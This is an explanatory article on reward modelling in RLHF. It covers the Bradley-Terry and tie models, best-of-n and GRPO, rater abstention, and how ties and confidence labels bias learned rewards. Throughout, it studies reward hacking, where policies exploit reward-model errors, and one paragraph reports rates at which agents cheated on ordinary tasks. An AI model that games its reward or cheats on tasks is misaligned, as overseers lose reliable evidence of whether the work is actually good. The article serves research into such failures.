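# Uncertainty and abstention in reward modelling

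## Why a policy finds the errors in a learned reward

Reward modelling trains AI systems on people's judgements of quality, for tasks where nobody can write a rule that separates good outputs from bad ones. Raters, who may be people or AI systems standing in for them, compare outputs. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict which outputs the raters prefer, and a second system, called the policy, then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers have used it to train summarisers, question-answering systems and general assistants.

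A reward model's scores are predictions, and some are wrong. Training pushes the policy towards outputs with high scores, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. When the policy gains reward through such errors instead of doing better, researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation. Work on uncertainty and abstention tries to limit the effect of these errors. Some methods let raters say they are unsure or decline to judge. Others have the reward model estimate how far off its score might be, and lower or withhold the reward when the estimated error is large.

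### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is a prompt, two responses to it, and a rater's verdict on which response is better. In the simplest version the rater has to choose one, though other versions also accept ties and refusals. Turning verdicts into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If response A has reward r(A) and response B has reward r(B), then

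P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%.

The reward model is typically a language model with an extra output that produces a single number. During training, it scores both responses in a recorded pair, and a logistic function converts the gap between the scores into a probability for each possible verdict. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual verdict. If the rater preferred A, the loss is 0.31 when the model scored A one point higher than B, and 1.31 when it scored A one point lower. Each training step raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, and raises it more when the model had given the verdict a low probability.

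The formula uses only the gap between two responses' scores. Adding five points to every response changes no probability and no loss, so a score of 3 has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The forced choice also does not record how strong a preference is. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that preferences held with probability 0.51 and 0.99 end up as the same label. If a hundred raters judged one pair and split 80 to 20, the loss would be lowest at a gap of log(0.8/0.2), about 1.4 points. With a single verdict, the loss for that pair taken alone keeps falling however large the gap becomes.

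### Three ways to use the score

The simplest way to use a learned reward is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training. It draws n responses to a prompt from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward score. This shifts the distribution of outputs away from the original model's. The shift is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The standard formula for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 for sixteen samples, 6 for a thousand and 10 for sixty thousand. The divergence therefore grows slowly even as the computation required increases greatly.

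Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from its starting model, so the standard objective charges for distance. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, training looks for the π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

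where x is a prompt, y a response that the policy gives to it, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Errors in the reward are therefore exponentiated too. If the reward model overrates one response by a single point and β is 1, the ratio of that response's probability to that of a correctly scored response is about 2.7 times what it should be. With β at 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

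The algorithm that carries out the search has to decide what counts as a high score for a given prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the common choice, trains a second network, the critic, to predict a baseline and credits each response with the difference. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a variant of PPO, does without the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one the advantage

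(its reward − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

Responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less so, with a cap on how much a single update can gain by changing a probability. If four responses score 1, 1, 1 and 3, the last gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Scores of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.02 produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when a checker marks answers right or wrong, a group in which all or none succeed has zero advantage for every response, so only the KL term contributes to the update. A learned reward seldom produces exactly equal scores. Four equally good responses will differ by some small scoring error, and GRPO turns that error into advantages as large as those from a real difference in quality.

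Some developers therefore avoid learned rewards where they can. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model with GRPO, using rules to check answers in reasoning tasks on the grounds that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. Rules cannot check whether an answer is helpful. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the same project added preference reward models for helpfulness and safety in a later phase of GRPO, after the rule-based phases had established the model's reasoning.

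### Selection favours overrated responses

A policy can exploit a reward model without knowing anything about it, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose that, in best-of-sixteen sampling, each candidate's true quality is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of sixteen standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the highest score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so each accounts for an average of 1.25 points of the highest score. The reward model therefore overrates the selected candidate by 1.25 points on average, even though its expected error across all sixteen candidates is zero.

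*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, when quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of a high score that reflects quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, the share is one half. If the error has three times the standard deviation of quality, its variance is nine times as large and the share is one tenth.

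Real reward models are more reliable on some responses than on others, which makes the problem worse. Suppose four of the sixteen candidates are of a kind that the reward model has rarely seen, with the usual spread of quality but an error whose standard deviation is 3. One of these four wins about 65% of the time, although they make up only a quarter of the pool and are no better than the other twelve. The average winning score rises from 2.5 to about 3.8, while the winner's average true quality falls from 1.25 to about 0.75, roughly what choosing among only four candidates with small errors would give. If someone knew which four scores were unreliable and discarded those candidates, the highest-scoring of the remaining twelve would have an average quality of 1.15, which recovers most of the loss. Pessimistic rewards are a gentler version of this, because they score responses below the reward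 model's best estimate where uncertainty is large.

Reinforcement learning repeats the selection over many rounds. Each update shifts the policy towards responses that scored well before, including those scored too highly by mistake, so the unreliable kind of response can grow beyond a quarter of the pool.

### The gold reward model experiments

Measuring reward hacking directly would mean repeatedly asking people how good the policy's outputs are. Gao and colleagues found a cheaper substitute, which much of the later work copies. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always in favour of the response with the higher gold score. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for testing. Finally,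 they optimised policies from the GPT-3 series against the proxies, using best-of-n and PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, peaked, and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under best-of-n followed

d · (a − b·d),

with a and b fitted to each proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning the best fit replaced b·d with b·log d. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which makes it more than a curve drawn through known points. Larger proxies had a smaller b and so a later, higher peak. A KL penalty bought nothing extra in these runs: it acted like stopping the training early, though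 the team warned that this finding could depend on their settings.

Independent noise like that in the first calculation cannot produce this fall, because it only makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses that drift outside the reward model's training data, where the patterns it learned no longer hold. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length. A policy that keeps lengthening its answers will then pass the point where length helps, while its score keeps climbing. In that region the errors are all overestimates, so they no longer average out to zero.

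Training on more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. For a simplified model in which a policy selects among normally distributed rewards, they proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the permitted KL divergence, whichever is smaller. The measured peaks closely fitted a straight line in √(log M). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but √(log M) by only 1.4. On this account, a developer cannot expect to solve the problem by collecting more comparisons, and so has a reason to ask which scores to trust.

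The experiments treat the gold model as the truth by definition, so they cannot reveal cases where it departs from what people want, or where raters approve of something that only looks right. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation.

Those policies are small by the standards of late 2026, but cheating is still common. In the 25 test scenarios of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest figure in *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 东方财富网.

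### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty in a reward model can have two sources, which need different remedies. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, gives the standard division. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data.

Epistemic uncertainty is high when, for example, a reward model trained on English conversations has to score legal advice in Welsh. Its score may be far off, but training on a few thousand comparisons of Welsh legal answers would largely fix that. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from disagreement among raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a long, warm letter of condolence to a brief, formal one. Another ten thousand comparisons would give a more precise estimate of that percentage, but the raters would still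 disagree. Aleatoric uncertainty can be large. When Aouad and colleagues sampled labels using Bradley-Terry probabilities, a third of the 300,000 labels differed from those the gold scores alone would have produced.

A standard reward model cannot distinguish these situations. It may assign a probability of 50% because raters split evenly on such pairs or because its training data included nothing like them, and the reward gap is zero in both cases. The Bradley-Terry formula represents uncertainty about the next verdict but has no term for uncertainty about the rewards, which was needed to identify the four unreliable candidates above.

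A reward model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that among all the pairs to which it gives 80%, raters prefer the favoured response in about 80%. Training on forced choices can make a model poorly calibrated. Gao and colleagues used gold labels that recorded narrow and wide margins alike as wins, and had to rescale the proxies' outputs afterwards to correct the probabilities.

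A reward model can also be well calibrated and still be useless. One that gives 50% to every pair is perfectly calibrated if the order of the responses is random, but it can't tell which response is better. Zhang and colleagues describe a related problem in language models that grade their own reasoning. Methods whose confidence matches accuracy well on average often fail to separate right from wrong attempts at a single question. Best-of-n and GRPO depend on such comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Calibration measured on samples from the starting model also may not hold for the responses that the policy produces after long optimization against the reward model.

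In reward modelling, abstention means that a rater, a reward model or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade responses directly) declines to judge a response because of uncertainty. This differs from a policy answering "I don't know", which is itself a response that a reward model can confidently score high or low. For example, if a policy is asked how many people lived in a certain village in 1840 and answers "412", a rater without census records has good reason to abstain. If an abstention counts as zero reward while "I don't know" gets a small positive score, training will favour "I don't know" on every question that the judge cannot check, including those that the policy could have answered correctly.

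## Ties, doubt and refusals to compare

A reward model learns from raters' verdicts, but raters do not always reach one. How a developer should treat a missing verdict depends on why it is missing. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot what to take for a sore knee. One response recommends paracetamol and the other ibuprofen. Both responses are clear and polite, and the rater has no medical training.

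The rater may think the responses are equally good. That would be a mistake, because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, and a pharmacist would choose paracetamol at once. Or the rater may suspect that one of the drugs is dangerous but not know which. Ten minutes on a reliable medical website could resolve that doubt. A rater who cannot understand its explanation of drug interactions is not competent to judge the responses, so a different rater must do it.

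Experts have trouble choosing too. Suppose both responses recommend paracetamol, one in two reassuring sentences and the other with a page of accurate warnings that may frighten the patient. A pharmacist can understand both perfectly and still be unable to rank them, because she has no way to weigh reassurance against completeness. A small improvement to one response can distinguish this from a tie. If the two were exactly equal, correcting a spelling mistake in one should make it the better response, so if she still cannot choose after the correction, they were not equal.

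Raters may decline to choose between two responses because they judge them equal, are unsure, lack the expertise to compare them, or see differences in qualities that do not trade off against each other. Only the first reason is evidence that the two rewards are equal. Unsure raters need more time or information, pairs beyond a rater's expertise should go to another rater, and qualities that do not trade off need separate scores. If the only alternative to choosing is a "tie" button, the interface records all four reasons as equality. For the warfarin pair, this is worse than having no label, because it trains the reward model to score a dangerous response as highly as a safe one. More verdicts from similar raters would only reinforce the error.

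### What raters may answer

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system that treated ties and doubt differently. The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Raters could pick a clip, click "tie" or click "can't tell". The researchers recorded a preference for the first clip as the probabilities (1, 0) and a tie as (½, ½), so the loss on a tie is lowest when the two clips' rewards are equal. They excluded comparisons marked "can't tell" from the data.

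Their instructions to raters distinguish ties from "can't tell". For a task where the goal was to keep a pendulum pointing up, raters were told to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen. But a visible pendulum that had not fallen counted as better than one the rater could not see. This rule turns some doubt into a preference for what the rater can check. It does not cover a fallen pendulum against an invisible one, so the labels may never establish whether leaving the screen is better than falling. The reward model's ranking of the two is then a guess, and the policy acts on it. The Atari instructions also asked raters to keep "can't tell" to a minimum unless they were truly confused.

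Later interfaces offer different alternatives to picking a winner. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models, offers "tie" and "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied nearly 1.8 million votes cast there between May 2023 and August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% and "both are bad" 17.0%, so more than a third of the votes named no winner. The researchers treat "both are bad" as a verdict that even the better answer falls below the voter's standard. A voter can reach that verdict while knowing which answer is less bad. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, so it cannot represent a judgement that both are low. Arena also has no button for visitors who are unsure or unable to judge, so they have to click one of the four buttons or leave without voting.

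*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons whose raters had no option to declare a tie. They chose among graded preferences or marked "Neither response is valid", and a single such mark removed the sample. Ties still appeared because the developers averaged several raters' scores and rounded the result, so slight preferences in opposite directions could cancel out. These ties reflect disagreement between raters, none of whom called the responses equal. The developers published the ties but did not train their reward models on them.

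Even a draw can be hard to interpret. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether draws on Arena-style sites mean that two models are equally able, as the usual rating systems assume. Draws made up 30 to 40% of the votes in their three datasets. When the researchers stopped adjusting the models' ratings after draws, the ratings predicted later votes slightly better, by 0.5 to 3% in relative terms. Draws were hardly more common between models with similar ratings. Models of unequal ability can both answer an easy factual question correctly, and draws were 37% more likely on questions that GPT-4.1 had graded as very easy and 35% more likely on the most objective ones.

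This result counts against treating a tie as evidence about the models. It is a weaker argument for discarding ties in reward modelling, where the score is for the response rather than the model, and two correct answers to an easy question deserve equal rewards. It also shows a problem with using one button for both equality and doubt. Ties between equally good responses are more common on easy questions and doubt is more common on hard ones, so the button groups some of the easiest comparisons with some of the hardest.

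### Two models of ties

The Bradley-Terry formula divides all the probability between two outcomes. Statisticians extended it to ties decades before anyone trained a reward model. Write Δ for the reward gap r(A) − r(B). P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed in 1967 that

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + θ · exp(−Δ)),

P(rater prefers B) = 1 / (1 + θ · exp(Δ)),

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) · P(rater prefers A) · P(rater prefers B),

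where θ is at least 1 and larger values make ties more common. At θ = 1 ties disappear and the Bradley-Terry model returns. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning. Rao and Kupper supposed that judges have a threshold of perception. A rater perceives the true gap plus some random noise, prefers A if the perceived gap is above log θ, prefers B if it is below −log θ, and otherwise declares a tie.

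Roger Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a different requirement, that the ratio of wins to losses should stay at exp(Δ) however common ties are. It makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of a preference. With D = exp(Δ/2) + exp(−Δ/2) + 2ν,

P(rater prefers A) = exp(Δ/2) / D,

P(rater prefers B) = exp(−Δ/2) / D,

P(tie) = 2ν / D,

where ν is zero or more. In both models, ties are most frequent when the rewards are equal. The share of ties is then (θ − 1)/(θ + 1) under Rao-Kupper and ν/(1 + ν) under Davidson, so θ = 2 and ν = 0.5 both give one third.

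Neither formula has a term for the rater's competence. Both assume that a rater who doesn't choose sees the rewards as close, which suits a "tie" button when raters also have a separate "can't tell" button. If laypeople also press the "tie" button when they don't understand medical answers, fitting either model to their responses will move the rewards of those answers closer together.

### How forced and discarded ties change the reward

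Suppose the true gap is 1 and the Rao-Kupper model holds with θ = 2. Raters then prefer A 57.6% of the time, prefer B 15.5% of the time, and declare a tie 26.9% of the time. Most preference datasets do not record ties, because the interface forced a choice or the developer discarded them. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data learns the wrong gap.

If raters who see no difference toss a coin, A gets half the ties and wins 71.0% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry gap that fits this is log(0.710/0.290), or about 0.90. Labelling each tie as half a win for each side gives the same gap, because the loss on that label is the average of the losses on the two opposite verdicts. It also removes the noise of the coin tosses. Both methods shrink the gap by mixing evenly split verdicts with the real preferences.

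Dropping the ties has the opposite effect. A wins 78.8% of the remaining comparisons, and the learned gap is about 1.31 when the true gap is 1. If every rater had to state even their faintest leaning, about 27% would lean towards B, the worse response. Of these, 42% see so little difference that they declare a tie, compared with 21% of those who lean towards A. Discarding ties therefore removes a larger share of the verdicts for B than of those for A.

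This exaggeration is a property of the Rao-Kupper model. Under Davidson's model, ties reduce both sides' win probabilities by the same proportion, so discarding them doesn't change the gap. The table shows the gap that a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn in each case when the true gap is 1.

| Treatment of ties | Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | Davidson, ν = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, raters toss a coin | 0.90 | 0.66 |
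| Half-and-half label | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Ties dropped | 1.31 | 1.00 |

A developer who has only the forced choices, or only the comparisons left after discarding ties, cannot tell from them which column applies.

These differences matter once training exponentiates the reward. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.90 gives a factor of about 7,900, a gap of 1 gives about 22,000, and a gap of 1.31 gives about 490,000. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, and none of the three treatments reverses the order of a pair.

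Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derived the general result for forced choices. If raters follow the Rao-Kupper model and choose at random on ties, the learned gap is

Δ + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²) · exp(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ · exp(−Δ)) ].

The added term always pulls the gap towards zero, by at most log((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5. When the true gap is small, the learned gap is a steady share of it, about 89% for θ = 2 and 56% for θ = 5. The theorem holds even with unlimited data, so collecting more forced choices does not help. However, it describes each pair separately. At θ = 2, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.90 and a gap of 2 becomes 1.83, which is more than twice 0.90. If three responses are spaced one point apart, no set of three scores can match the formula for every pair, so a reward model can only approximate it.

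The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that forced choices on ties are random. Under the threshold account, a rater who perceives a difference too small to reach the threshold still leans slightly one way. If raters follow that leaning when forced to choose, their choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the learned gap is 1.00. Forcing a choice would then give a better result than any row in the table.

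It would be much worse if raters fell back on something visible but irrelevant. If two responses are equally good, θ is still 2, and raters who see no difference pick the longer response 80% of the time, the longer response wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward model then learns a bonus of 0.41 points for length alone. A layperson choosing between two medical answers is likely to rely on cues such as length or a confident tone.

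There is little direct evidence about how raters judge responses that differ only slightly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices, using a scale that included "about the same". They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers found verdicts of "slightly better" so inconsistent that they tested their models only on pairs that raters had called "much better". In this small sample, weak preferences seem noisy, but the study cannot separate random noise from a consistent influence of length or tone.

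### Experiments on training with ties

Liu and colleagues tested their correction on an Anthropic dataset of more than 160,000 human comparisons, none of them ties. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's reward is β · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), which measures how much more probable the response has become than under the starting model. During training they subtracted the bias that their theorem predicts. In a model with 160 million parameters, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 53% without the correction to 60% at θ = 5. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters, trained with the correction, beat one trained without it in 56% of decided comparisons judged by Llama 3 and 54% of those judged by Qwen2.

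These gains probably do not come from modelling the raters better. A θ of 5 predicts ties on two thirds of equal pairs and on nearly a fifth of pairs with a gap as large as 3. But when the researchers asked the same two language models to find ties in the dataset, Llama 3 marked only 847 pairs (about 0.5%) and Qwen2 marked 3,553 (about 2%). Liu and colleagues note that the correction also works as a margin, because the model has to separate the two responses further to reach the same loss. The margin alone could explain the improvement.

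Liu and colleagues then trained on the ties that the language models had marked. Because so few ties would have had little effect in the full dataset, they used a smaller one and varied its share of ties. The policy trained with the Rao-Kupper loss did better against ordinary DPO as the share of ties grew, and did best when every pair was a tie. In that case, ordinary DPO was trained to prefer one response over the other in pairs labelled as equal, which makes it a weak baseline. They regard the lack of ties marked by people as the main limitation of their work.

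Chen, Yang and colleagues constructed their ties from automatic scores. A translation model produced 32 translations of each of several thousand sentences, and an automatic quality metric scored them. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two closest in score made a tied pair, with the slightly higher one as the nominal winner. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse, and a similar experiment on summaries had the same outcome. This fits the common practice of discarding pairs of similar responses before DPO, as the developers of Llama 3 did. When the Rao-Kupper or Davidson loss replaced the Bradley-Terry loss, training on both clear and tied pairs gave about the same quality as ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

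So the ties did not raise the best quality, but they reduced how far the policy had to move from its starting model to reach it. This matters because Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall as policies moved far from their starting models.

The study's clearest result is that a model trained without ties gives tied pairs large reward gaps. At β = 0.1, the model trained only on clear pairs gave new tied translation pairs gaps with a standard deviation of 13.2, although the average gap for clear pairs was only 8.2. It assigned near-certain preferences between nearly identical translations, and the direction varied from pair to pair. Training with ties and the Rao-Kupper loss cut the standard deviation to 1.3. The share of tied pairs classified correctly rose from 33% to 72%, while the share of clear pairs classified correctly fell from 87% to 75%. The simple calculation with a gap of 1.31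 misses this effect, which arises because nothing in training without ties pushes a flexible network to give similar scores to close pairs.

Both experiments used ties that no person had declared. *Reward Lightning* (2026) instead trains a reward model for generated video on people's verdicts of A, B or tie, using the Rao-Kupper formula with its tie parameter set to 5. Its stated reason is the same failure, that the plain Bradley-Terry loss often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps.

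AI raters seem to declare ties less often than people do. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, judging single-turn conversations from Arena, called only 4.25% of them ties, even though the tie option included cases where both responses were poor. It chose the opposite winner from the human voter 1,102 times, compared with 817 times for a method that scored responses by the key facts they contained. Newer models have replaced GPT-4.1, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and may behave differently. Still, a developer who replaces human raters with an AI rater may unintentionally bring back forced choices, even if the rater is allowed to declare ties.

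### Which comparisons go missing

Discarding "can't tell" answers avoids adding false labels, but it skews the dataset because raters abstain more on some topics than on others. Suppose that 10% of the pairs in a dataset concern medicine, and that raters abstain on 60% of those and 5% of the rest. After the developer discards the abstentions, medicine makes up only 4.5% of the data. The remaining medical pairs are also unusual, because they are the ones where a layperson felt able to choose, perhaps because one response was visibly careless. The reward model therefore gets the least training on the kinds of pairs that raters found hardest to judge. Accuracy on held-out comparisons will not reveal this problem if the test set was made in the same way, because it will lack the same kinds of pairs.

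Statisticians distinguish two cases. In the first, raters abstain for reasons that the reward model can detect from the prompt and the responses, such as the subject being medicine. Discarding these abstentions leaves fewer comparisons on that subject and more epistemic uncertainty, which further verdicts from competent raters would reduce. In the second, the chance of abstaining on a given pair depends on which response the rater would have preferred. The remaining verdicts are then also biased, and collecting more data in the same way will not remove the bias. Ties under the Rao-Kupper model are an example, since raters who lean towards the worse response drop out twice as often.

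HelpSteer3-Preference shows how rules for skipping tasks leave gaps in a dataset. Its guidelines required raters to flag, rather than rate, any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. Even a rater who knew the answer to the warfarin question would have had to skip it. Raters also skipped tasks for reasons of competence. Those on the multilingual part skipped tasks that needed coding, and those on the coding part skipped tasks that were largely not in English. Both groups would therefore skip a request in Korean for a Python function, and Wang and colleagues list such requests among the dataset's gaps. They did recruit specialists for science and code, which fills some of the gaps that generalists leave. A policy trained against the resulting reward model may still receive coding requests in Korean, and the reward model will still score its answers.

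Discarding ties can also remove most of a dataset. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) applied fixed rules to 3,600 comparisons of answers to legal questions and kept only the 1,220 that were not ties. When the supplied documents could not answer the question, the rules ranked a response that declined to answer above one that tried, and counted two attempts as a tie whatever they said. Because ties were discarded, the reward model could not learn from those questions that a hedged guess is better than an invented court ruling.

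Raters may also become less willing to rank the same models over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed pairs of Arena models whose versions stayed fixed. On the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. The rise also appeared within individual voters, so newcomers do not explain it. A developer who discards "both are bad" votes will collect fewer comparisons of the same two models each month. Among the remaining votes, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. These refusals seem to have reduced the amount of data without biasing it towards either model, at least on average across subjects.

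All of this assumes that raters abstain because a comparison is hard, but they might also abstain to save effort. HelpSteer3-Preference gave them a reason to, since flagging a task ended it, while a full rating required scores on five scales and a written explanation for each response. Christiano and colleagues may have had a similar worry, since they asked raters to keep "can't tell" to a minimum.

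Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, cite survey research to argue that offering an "unsure" option does not encourage people to settle for the first acceptable answer. They asked 480 online workers to label images of digits by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. On average, 14% of the workers who saw an ordinary handwritten digit used "unsure" at least once, compared with 42% for images generated to be ambiguous.

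That is somewhat reassuring, but the workers had little to gain from choosing "unsure", because they had to answer for all ten digits anyway and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check. Raters comparing two long medical answers could save many minutes by choosing "can't tell". A direct test of whether they abstain to save effort would randomly assign raters to interfaces with and without the option and include some pairs with an obvious winner. Raters who often abstained on the obvious pairs would be saving effort, and discarding their abstentions would lose little information, though the fee would be wasted. Other raters' abstentions would show which comparisons need a better-qualified rater.

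## Degrees of confidence and disagreement between raters

Many interfaces ask raters to attach a degree to their choice of response, such as "slightly better" or "70% confident". This rating can mix up three quantities: how much better one response is (strength), how sure the rater is that the verdict is right (sureness), and what share of other raters would give the same verdict (agreement).

Suppose two explanations of photosynthesis are identical except for one misspelt word. Almost every rater will pick the correctly spelt one and be sure of it, though the difference is tiny. A layperson judging the two answers about warfarin may half remember a warning about ibuprofen. She thinks paracetamol is much the better answer but is only 60% sure, while pharmacists would all agree that it is. If a user asks for a cruel joke about a politician, half the raters may strongly prefer a response that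 tells it and the other half one that declines, with every rater certain.

| Pair | Strength | Sureness | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One misspelt word | Slight | 99% | 99% |
| Paracetamol or ibuprofen, judged by a layperson | Large | 60% | Near 100% among pharmacists |
| Cruel joke told or declined | Large | 99% | 50% |

A developer who sees only a confidence score of 0.6 cannot tell whether to check a fact (such as a drug interaction), collect more verdicts, or accept that people disagree.

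Strong preferences in opposite directions are common in real data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets with several raters per pair: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000. In 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. The researchers looked for causes in small samples of these disagreements. Length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to only 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement they saw came from taste or vague prompts, so more careful rating would not have removed it.

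### How each quantity enters the loss

A developer can put a degree into the training loss as a soft label, a weight or a margin. With Δ again as the reward gap, σ as the logistic function and p as the label, which is 1 if A won outright, the cross-entropy loss is

−p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(Δ)),

and its gradient with respect to the gap is σ(Δ) − p. Training moves the gap against the gradient, so the upward push is p − σ(Δ). At a gap of zero, a pair labelled 1.0 pushes the gap up with a force of 0.5, and the same pair labelled 0.6 with a force of 0.1. The label of 0.6 stops pushing when the gap reaches log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41 points, and pulls the gap back if it goes further. The label of 1.0 never stops.

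A weight w multiplies the whole loss for a pair, and therefore the push. A margin m replaces Δ with Δ − m. The table gives the upward push at three gaps.

| Treatment of the pair | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Label 0.6 | 0.10 | −0.13 | −0.35 |
| Label 1.0, weight 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Label 1.0, margin 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

A label of 0.6 and a weight of 0.2 produce the same first training step, but the label sets a target for the reward gap between the two responses, while the weight only sets how much the pair counts relative to other pairs.

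Soft labels suit agreement between raters better than one rater's confidence, because the Bradley-Terry model already treats the label as the probability that a rater prefers A. If the layperson's 60% confidence on the warfarin pair becomes a label of 0.6, the reward model learns a gap of 0.41 points between a safe answer and a dangerous one. Giving her label a low weight does less harm, because a pharmacist's judgment on a similar pair can then outweigh hers.

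Even a graded label may measure none of the three quantities. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) trained simulated robots with labels that could take any value from 0 to 1, and the robots earned more reward than with labels of 0, ½ and 1. However, a program calculated each graded label from the true reward of the preferred clip alone, so two excellent and almost equal clips got a label close to 1.

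Margins are usually based on strength of preference. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, raters marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure", and the loss used a larger margin for stronger preferences. The layperson with the warfarin pair cannot use this scale to report both a large difference and her doubt about it. If she chooses the last category, her answer is indistinguishable from that of a rater who is certain that the two responses are nearly equal.

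Margins worsen calibration. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer A, and that every verdict carries a margin of 1, whichever way it goes. The gap would settle at 1.39 points without the margin, which corresponds to the correct 80%, but the margin raises it to 2.15, which corresponds to 90%. Meta's developers saw something similar across whole datasets, where the margin split the reward scores into two clusters and larger margins made the split stronger. They kept the margin because it could improve accuracy on helpfulness, especially for pairs with a clear difference.

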